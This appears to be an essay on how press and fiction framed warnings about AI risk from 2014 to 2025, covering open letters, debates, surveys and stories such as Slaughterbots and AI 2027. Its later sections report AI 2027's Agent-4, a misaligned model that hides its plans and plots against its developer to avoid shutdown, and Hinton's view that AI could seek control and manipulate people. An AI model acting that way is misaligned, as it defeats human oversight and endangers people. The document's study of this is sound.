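*Transcendence* gave a newspaper a reason to print an argument that was almost fifty years old. It's hard to say how much the film helped, since Hawking was famous enough to be heard without it. The drawback is easier to see, because the article reminds readers of a film but doesn't explain why a machine would do anything harmful, so they have to supply the motive themselves.

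Some readers interpreted the warning through familiar science fiction. Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on health and spirituality, responded to a version of the article in the Huffington Post with *Why “Intelligent” Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*. He took its subject to be "a familiar sci-fi theme", machines that turn on their masters, and treated most of it with amusement. A blogger, Wei, agreed with the scientists in *We should take Skynet seriously*, but the title named a fictional computer they hadn't mentioned. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* went straight from the warning to a critic's opinion of *Transcendence*, a film the reporter hadn't seen. None of the three took from the article the idea of a misspecified goal, though three readers are not much evidence about the public.

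In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell explained that a system's objective often depends on only some of the things the system can affect, and that the system will then tend to push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between farmland and a river, and is scored only on the size of the harvest, which grows with every unit the fields receive. It will give the fields all 100 units, even though its owners might have been happy with 70 for the fields and 30 for the river. Russell called this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Wiener had drawn nearly the same moral from "The Monkey's Paw" fifty years earlier.

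In his undated slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell lists "spontaneous malevolence" among the common misconceptions about the danger, and replies that one needs to assume only "competent decision making". Readers of the newspaper would have learned from a sentence like that how the real worry differs from the one in the film.

### What the letter asked for

In early January 2015, about 70 researchers spent three days at a Puerto Rican hotel discussing AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, organised the meeting and invited no reporters so that people would speak freely. On 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*), the institute published a letter that grew out of the same effort. Over 70 scientists had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from CSER, a Cambridge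 centre that studies existential risk. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

In the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and is becoming valuable enough for small improvements to attract large investments. They think it might help to end disease and poverty. They therefore recommend research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and want economists, lawyers and philosophers to take part. They cite the AAAI panel as a forerunner. The letter's most ominous phrases are "potential pitfalls" and "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories don't mention extinction or superintelligence, or call for anyone to slow down or stop. An attached list of research topics does include the possibility of losing control of AI systems, alongside matters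 such as liability for driverless car crashes.

The letter was mild enough that people who disagreed about the dangers of superintelligence could all sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on those dangers, signed, and so did Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought they were greatly exaggerated. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and the three founders of DeepMind also signed. The letter showed that leading researchers considered safety a respectable subject, but they could sign it without believing in runaway AI.

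### "Protect Mankind From Machines"

In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published by the news site CNET, Statt (2015) began by saying that we are decades away from "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal*, wrote that the signatories promised AI wouldn't end humanity and that the institute wanted more regulation, which the letter doesn't request. The article was illustrated with a picture of a Terminator robot. The text of BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was more accurate than its headline, describing a pledge to ensure that research benefits mankind. But it also quoted Hawking's remark from a month earlier that AI could "spell the end of the human race", which a reader could easily take for the view of everyone who had signed.

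Agence France-Presse used none of this. Its report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), had an accurate headline and listed the research topics, including loss of control.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of "lying to you". It said they had read a letter online, interviewed nobody who wrote it, and padded their stories with old quotations from Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the fears the press was spreading and to draw attention to nearer problems. He said people could worry about an AI takeover, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

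*Popular Science* was right about the headlines, but it made the letter's backers sound more relaxed than they were. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and said he could imagine scenarios from which civilisation would not recover. The magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. It had also attributed the fear largely to two celebrities, although Russell's name headed the list of prominent signatories. Journalists were correct that some of these people feared extinction, but wrong to report that fear as the content of the letter.

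Selman's example also makes it harder to separate the sensible worries from the sensational ones. He said that people often give AI systems fairly high-level goals, and that researchers should make sure the systems don't reach them in dramatically unexpected ways. This is the problem of the gardener with the bucket, and it also underlies Russell's case for worrying about superintelligence. The two men disagreed mainly about how capable the machines would become. Selman thought it "much less clear" that computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that there might be fundamental barriers. That was a reasonable opinion in 2015, when no program was close to being either. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

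The pictures in press coverage bothered the institute for years. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. This was an exaggeration, since The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* used machines from the film *I, Robot* instead. But even Walsh (2015), who had signed the letter, wrote about it in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* under a photograph of a Terminator painted on a brick wall, which an editor had probably chosen. The letter concerned software in general, and "robust and beneficial" is hard for a picture editor to illustrate in a few minutes.

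### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a former member of the AAAI panel, was by 2015 chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February of that year, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might be serious one day, but it was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

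Ng's evidence for this came from machine translation. Translation programs had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

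Part of this argument is aimed at the films. Ng said he saw no way for his software to "turn evil" and no progress towards consciousness, but the machine in Russell's example could drain the river without being evil or conscious.

The claim about time is more relevant, and Russell answered it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought AI development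 was more like preparing to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

The asteroid comparison assumes a predictable arrival, which Ng denied. An astronomer can calculate when an asteroid will hit, but nobody could do that for superintelligence. Still, the case for starting early doesn't depend on knowing the date. At a public debate in June 2015, experts' estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. If it takes 20 years to work out how to control such a machine, people can safely wait 130 years to begin if the machine is 150 years away, but they are already five years late if it is 15 years away. Waiting makes sense only if one is confident that the short estimates are wrong, and the translation programs didn't justify that confidence.

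In his slides, Russell gave a historical reason for caution. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It's a good story but a selective one, because people forget the dismissals that no breakthrough followed.

Ng's timescale has since come to look too long. He was right that machines and people learn differently, and language models still need far more text than any person reads, but engineers were able to supply it. His remark about productive work proved wrong sooner. Within a few years, Paul Christiano, who had signed the letter as a graduate student, helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which companies later used to make chatbots follow instructions. The method has flaws, but researchers could only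 discover them by trying it.

### The panel in Washington

The June debate took place at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (ITIF, 2015), the foundation attributed much of the public's fear to popular culture and named that year's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, *Ex Machina* and *Terminator: Genisys*. It ended its summary of the debate, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (ITIF, 2015), with a joke about Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

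Russell told the audience that AI researchers were driving the human race towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol before they got there. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that AI systems were very limited. According to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015), she said that robots that play football very well by 2050 won't be able to do anything else, such as scramble eggs or speak a language. This accurately described the systems of 2015. A single language model can now write programs, translate and explain how to scramble eggs, although getting a robot to cook them is harder.

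Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time. He supported work on safety and wanted to double or triple spending on AI research, but he objected to talking about catastrophe in public. According to InsideSources, he scolded his fellow panellists for suggesting to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation concerned with superintelligence, replied that even a 5% chance of wiping out the human race would be a very big deal. With about 7.3 billion people alive in 2015, a 5% chance of killing everyone equals 365 million deaths on average. Soares offered the 5% as a supposition, so the calculation shows only why a small probability would matter.

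Soares agreed with Atkinson that the coverage was often sensational. He said it was very hard for him to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

None of the panellists wanted to stop AI research. According to CIO, even Atkinson accepted that people should turn back if the risk proved too high. So the panellists disagreed more about what researchers should tell the public than about what researchers should do.

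### The Luddite award

In December the foundation nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, which ITIF (2015) described as a prize for whoever had done most to "smash the engines of innovation". The nine other nominees included the state of Wyoming and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the "alarmists" had won with 27% of a public vote.

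Atkinson defended the choice by arguing that fully autonomous systems were "more like a century than a decade" away, so it was too early to worry about Skynet. He also argued that frightened politicians and voters would stop supporting AI research, and that any remaining money would go to controlling AI instead of improving it. He conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites personally, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quotes the foundation's definition of a Luddite as someone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That definition fits Bill Joy's plan to give up research better than it fits the open letter, which the founders of DeepMind signed.

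Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the worry about money fit poorly with the facts. Companies were spending billions on AI, and Musk had just helped to found OpenAI with a promised $1 billion. Atkinson's forecast looks even less accurate now. Investment in AI grew enormously while the warnings became louder, and OpenAI, which Musk backed partly out of fear of AI, became one of the companies that train the most capable models. The alarm may have sped up research, if it affected the pace at all.

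Etzioni also made the charge of Luddism, although he had signed the letter. He compared the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and he used Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Russell replied in 2019 that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a reactor needs control. He added that ignorance of computers could hardly explain why Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky were worried.

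Russell also used Atkinson's concern about progress against him, arguing that people lose the benefits of a technology when its makers fail to prevent disasters. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident, and by 2019 four other European countries had announced plans to do the same. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before the accident. Atkinson could fairly reply that public fear caused much of this decline, but the fear followed accidents that engineers might have prevented by taking warnings more seriously.

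## The open letters and resignation of 2023

The 2015 letter had not called for a slowdown. In March 2023 some of its signers, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked AI companies to pause training stronger models for six months. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, about four months earlier and had just released a much better model, GPT-4. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the neural networks behind such systems, left Google and spoke about the danger, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction.

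### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for a pause in AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key company, and governments were to impose one if the companies couldn't agree quickly. Meanwhile, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-made material and liability for harm caused by AI.

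The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Their *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested limiting the computation used to train a model, since nobody can measure a model's power before training it. The staff cited the biologists' moratorium before the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a precedent. Horvitz and Selman had set that precedent aside in 2009 because AI was not moving fast, but that reason no longer applied.

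More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter came out on 28 March, and the institute now lists 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its release and people maliciously added names. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause, according to an Associated Press report relayed in The Vindicator's *Is AI future closer than originally thought?* Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the letter understated the danger, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium.

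No pause took place. In the same week as the institute's letter, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The institute could cite this as a sign of some official interest, although UNESCO did not ask any company to stop training.

### Why people signed

Few of the early signatories had expected a pause. Two students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people, most of them among the first to sign, for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. One of them, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, doubted that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

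Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of them also did not, in one signatory's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter describe, though the researchers give no exact count. Many worried more about false information, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Others were alarmed that engineers were releasing systems they didn't understand. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who feared human extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

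The letter's signatories mainly wanted to get attention. Some hoped to alert regulators, and Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed the companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know.

The sample was small and included many people from MIT, and about three-quarters of those approached didn't reply, so it can't establish how many signatories feared extinction. But it does show that a signature is poor evidence of that fear. Newspapers that treated the signatures as predictions of an AI apocalypse were counting people like Vardi, who signed but told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us."

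Struckman and Kupiec think the public sees AI either as a terrifying destroyer, an image they blame on sensational media, or as a shiny new toy that helps with homework and will someday bring utopia. They call both pictures caricatures, and most of the people they interviewed also saw a wide gap between AI and the public's idea of it. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, blamed the popular press and research that nobody had reviewed properly. He thought the resulting misunderstanding led people to neglect the potential harm.

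### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. Metz (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, published in the *New York Times* on 1 May, that Hinton didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit, and that he gave notice in April. Hinton thought the article implied that he had left to attack Google, and he corrected this the same day in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had behaved very responsibly.

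In an interview with Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, Hinton also gave more ordinary reasons for leaving Google. He was 75 and found the technical work harder, and he thought people would more readily believe his praise of Google if he no longer worked there.

For nearly all of his fifty years in the field, Hinton had assumed that brains were better than anything he could build. He told Lazarus that he began to doubt this when a Google language model explained why a joke was funny. He was also struck by how easily digital systems share knowledge. If a thousand copies of a model each study a different subject, every copy can soon know all thousand, while human teachers have to pass on each subject slowly. He now thought machines might become more intelligent than people in twenty years, or perhaps five.

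Hinton described instrumental convergence in plain language. He expected people to let AI systems choose their own subgoals because this makes the systems efficient, and he compared a system seeking control to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton added, at a conference two days after the *Times* article, that machines could learn manipulation from novels and from Machiavelli. They could then get people to act for them without controlling anything physical.

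Lazarus pressed Hinton for the probability that AI would kill billions of people, and Hinton offered 50%. He used a rule that he attributed to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal and said he was summarising sloppily: if there are two possibilities and you understand very little, give each half. His 50% amounts to saying that he didn't know, because the rule's result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If AI might kill humanity, take control without killing anyone, or do neither, the same rule gives the first outcome a probability of one in three.

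Hinton had no policy to propose. He told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause, because China would not join one, and he told the conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution". He wanted people to think hard about whether a solution existed. But DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he also said scientists should make sure they can control AI before they expand it, which would amount to a pause if companies followed this advice.

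### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

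Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 other signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, and nobody from the leadership of Meta, Facebook's owner, had signed.

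Altman and Hassabis had not agreed to the pause in March, but signing the sentence committed them to nothing. The sentence proposes no measure and names nobody who should act, so a company could sign it and begin training a larger model the same day. It also does not explain how AI might cause extinction, so people who disagreed about that could all sign, and readers had to imagine the cause for themselves.

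Governments were already discussing the risk of extinction from AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote on the day of the statement that the British prime minister's office had invoked this risk and that a White House strategy document mentioned it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess such risks, says it also came up in the European Parliament before Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October, required much less than a pause.

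The warnings probably helped to put extinction on these agendas, but their effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had shown officials what the technology could do. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 134,000 people have signed.

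### Distraction and advertising

The main objection came from researchers who study the harm AI already does. The institute had cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" in support of the pause letter, but Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts people from companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power. They also thought such talk exaggerates what the products can do, so that people trust them too much and blame the machine instead of its maker when something goes wrong.

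Other critiques made the commercial side of the charge more explicit. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the four, and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote of "glorified press releases about existential risks" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. *Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, and that this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies.

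Gebru and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's first two questions are about propaganda and jobs, and the critics welcomed its proposal for watermarks. They were right that the signatories ignored exploited workers and stolen data. Their complaint that the letter exaggerated the abilities of AI systems is less convincing now that those systems have improved greatly.

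The charge of advertising also fits the May statement better than the earlier letter. The letter called for a six-month ban on training better models, which is an unlikely way to advertise them, and the companies that sold them turned it down. The executives who signed the May statement are easier to suspect, because they gained a reputation for candour without giving anything up. But Hinton and Bengio signed it too, and a claim can be true even if a company benefits from making it.

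Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the charge of distraction by saying that society can manage urgent harms while it prepares for catastrophes. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, listed more than a dozen present harms that he wanted people to take more seriously. He compared the objection to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change. The comparison shows that both dangers could deserve attention, but it doesn't show that people have enough attention for both.

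### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short summaries, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, such as bias and false information, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

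Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower. The table shows the changes Hoes and Gilardi found after people read the existential headlines.

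| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
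| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction claim, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Participants there also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

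Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least straight away. But the critics were also worried about newspapers, regulators and funders. A parliamentary committee with time for only one danger has to choose, even if its members rate two equally high. The experiments could not measure that choice, or whether years of such headlines have a different effect from five headlines. They also could not show whether alarm helps companies raise money. Hoes concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

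Advocates' talk of extinction may also do little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warning relates to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What still sounded like fiction

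The pause letter's signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", roughly as Čapek's robots do. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar connection to fiction in the title of their reply on AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Yet in a post that Techdirt quotes, Narayanan also called these "valid long-term concerns" and complained that people used them to divert attention from present harms.

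At a White House briefing on 30 March, the reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if someone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions. The room laughed. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed as she replied, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something." Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* called the subject a "robot apocalypse" and the killers self-aware machines, although the letter mentions neither robots nor self-awareness.

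The extinction statement was even easier to fit to a film because it included no explanation. An editor at *The Vindicator*, an Ohio newspaper, introduced it by retelling the plot of *The Terminator*, which she had once thought far-fetched. "Brace yourself. The future is now," she wrote. The film made her take the warning more seriously, but her retelling also added a nuclear war and a "sentient computer system" that the signatories had not mentioned.

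Tegmark proposed a different film, telling readers of *Time* that they were living through *Don't Look Up*. In that 2021 satire, scientists find an object heading for Earth, and politicians, celebrities and businesspeople ignore or exploit the news. The object has no mind, so nobody can mistake it for a spiteful one. Tegmark wrote that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it had become "competent", with goals unlike ours, and not because it had "turned evil or conscious". People likewise wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it. He also quoted Good's sentence about the last invention in full, including the condition that the machine be docile. The comparison with the film falls short because the film's scientists can calculate the collision and its doubters are fools, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether anything is coming.

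Hinton was less careful to keep fiction out. He told Lazarus that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens "speak very good English". When Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, Hinton smiled and answered with a version of HAL's line from *2001*, "I'm sorry, Dave. I can't answer that question." He also used Wiener's old fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom causes trouble because it keeps doing what it was told, but he changed its meaning. He asked Lazarus to imagine a household robot much smarter than its owner, wondered whether it would keep doing what it was told, and compared this to the apprentice's situation.

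The signatories also disagreed about consciousness. In the summary of his undated MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton says he will speculate on why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover, and he attacks the idea that AI systems can't have emotions or "genuine desires". He may be right, but Tegmark's argument doesn't require machines to have emotions or desires, and a listener who hears both men could reasonably conclude that the films were right about the machines' motive after all.

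## Researchers who wrote their own stories, 2017 to 2025

Some people who were tired of seeing warnings about AI illustrated with a Terminator wrote stories of their own. Stuart Russell helped make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about killer drones. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence arrives. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a fictional catastrophe in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of these stories features a machine that becomes conscious and hates its makers, but they all keep other parts of that older plot.

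### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, to coincide with United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. It opens with a staged product launch, where a company's chief executive shows an applauding audience a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognises a face, flies at its target's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unidentified attackers soon use swarms of these drones to kill politicians, and then students who shared a political video. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists. He and the institute wanted a treaty to ban such weapons.

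By 22 December the film had more than 2 million views and had prompted dozens of news stories, according to one of its critics, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument, and that its slick production hid "its leaps of logic".

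Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four things Scharre thought viewers had to assume: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence against the drones will work, governments can't keep them away from terrorists, and terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. He called these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen.

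Russell, Max Tegmark and two colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his final response, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree about what a technology can do may still disagree about how institutions will react to it. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) also acknowledged that several non-state groups had attacked with large numbers of drones in the previous few weeks. These attacks made his doubts about terrorists' abilities seem less justified, though they were nothing like the mass killings in the film.

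The drones in *Slaughterbots* obey their owners, who have ordinary political motives, so the film is about weapons rather than runaway AI. Scharre made the same distinction on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that mentioned *The Matrix* and *2001*. He said that a human is always involved at some level and that the technology changes where that involvement occurs. *Slaughterbots* still keeps the most visually striking part of *The Terminator*, a machine with a body that hunts people down.

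The UN meetings ended inconclusively, without the treaty the film had promoted. According to *Killer Robots Are Here*, a later article on AI weapons, 30 countries supported a ban, but China, Russia and the United States blocked it.

### How *AI 2027* turned forecasts into a plot

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the non-profit AI Futures Project to write a sequel to a scenario he had published in 2021. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tried to be as concrete as possible because claims about the future are often too vague to check. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style, and his co-authors credit him with "the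 fun parts of the story".

The plot depends on a number the authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. The authors assume that better algorithms account for about half of normal progress and extra computing power for the other half, which AI does not speed up. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast as usual (half of 10 plus half of 1). In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 10 in June 2027 and 50 in September.

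The authors dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would take to reach it alone, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. An AI that can do the work of the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, one that can do the work of the best human AI researchers in August, and superintelligence in December. The authors thought it plausible that progress through these milestones could be up to five times slower or faster.

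OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to help build the next. China steals one in February 2027, and after that neither side wants to slow down. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part was meant to make it honest, and on most subjects that part could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up caring about succeeding and advancing AI research. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects, and it plots against OpenBrain to avoid being shut down.

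The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the competition continues and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, people stop in time, build AI they can oversee and negotiate a carefully managed future. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reader at MIRI, Soares's institute, considered the race ending the only realistic one and thought the alternative needed "wildly optimistic miracles".

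Agent-4 fits the researchers' warning much better than Skynet does, because it has no body, no moment of awakening and no grudge, and it hides its plans while it could still lose. "AI 2027" still gives readers a villain with a name and a secret plan, in a story with spies and a worried president. Its authors seem to have been uneasy about this, since they introduce Agent-4's likes and dislikes with the words "at the risk of anthropomorphizing".

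### Its readers

Yoshua Bengio recommended *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) began by asking when Skynet would be "fully operational". The next day, in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, Douthat (2025) explained the forecast's bad ending by referring readers to the *Terminator* films. He took the forecast seriously but still used the plot that its authors had avoided.

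Vice President JD Vance told Douthat later that month that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI were escaping human control, Vance did not rule it out, but he worried that China would not stop. It was remarkable for a vice president to discuss the question. His answer was much the same as the reasoning that leads to disaster in the story's race ending, so he may have learned about the danger from the story without changing his view of the competition. The group has kept its access to politicians, and one of its members testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

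### How its forecasts have fared

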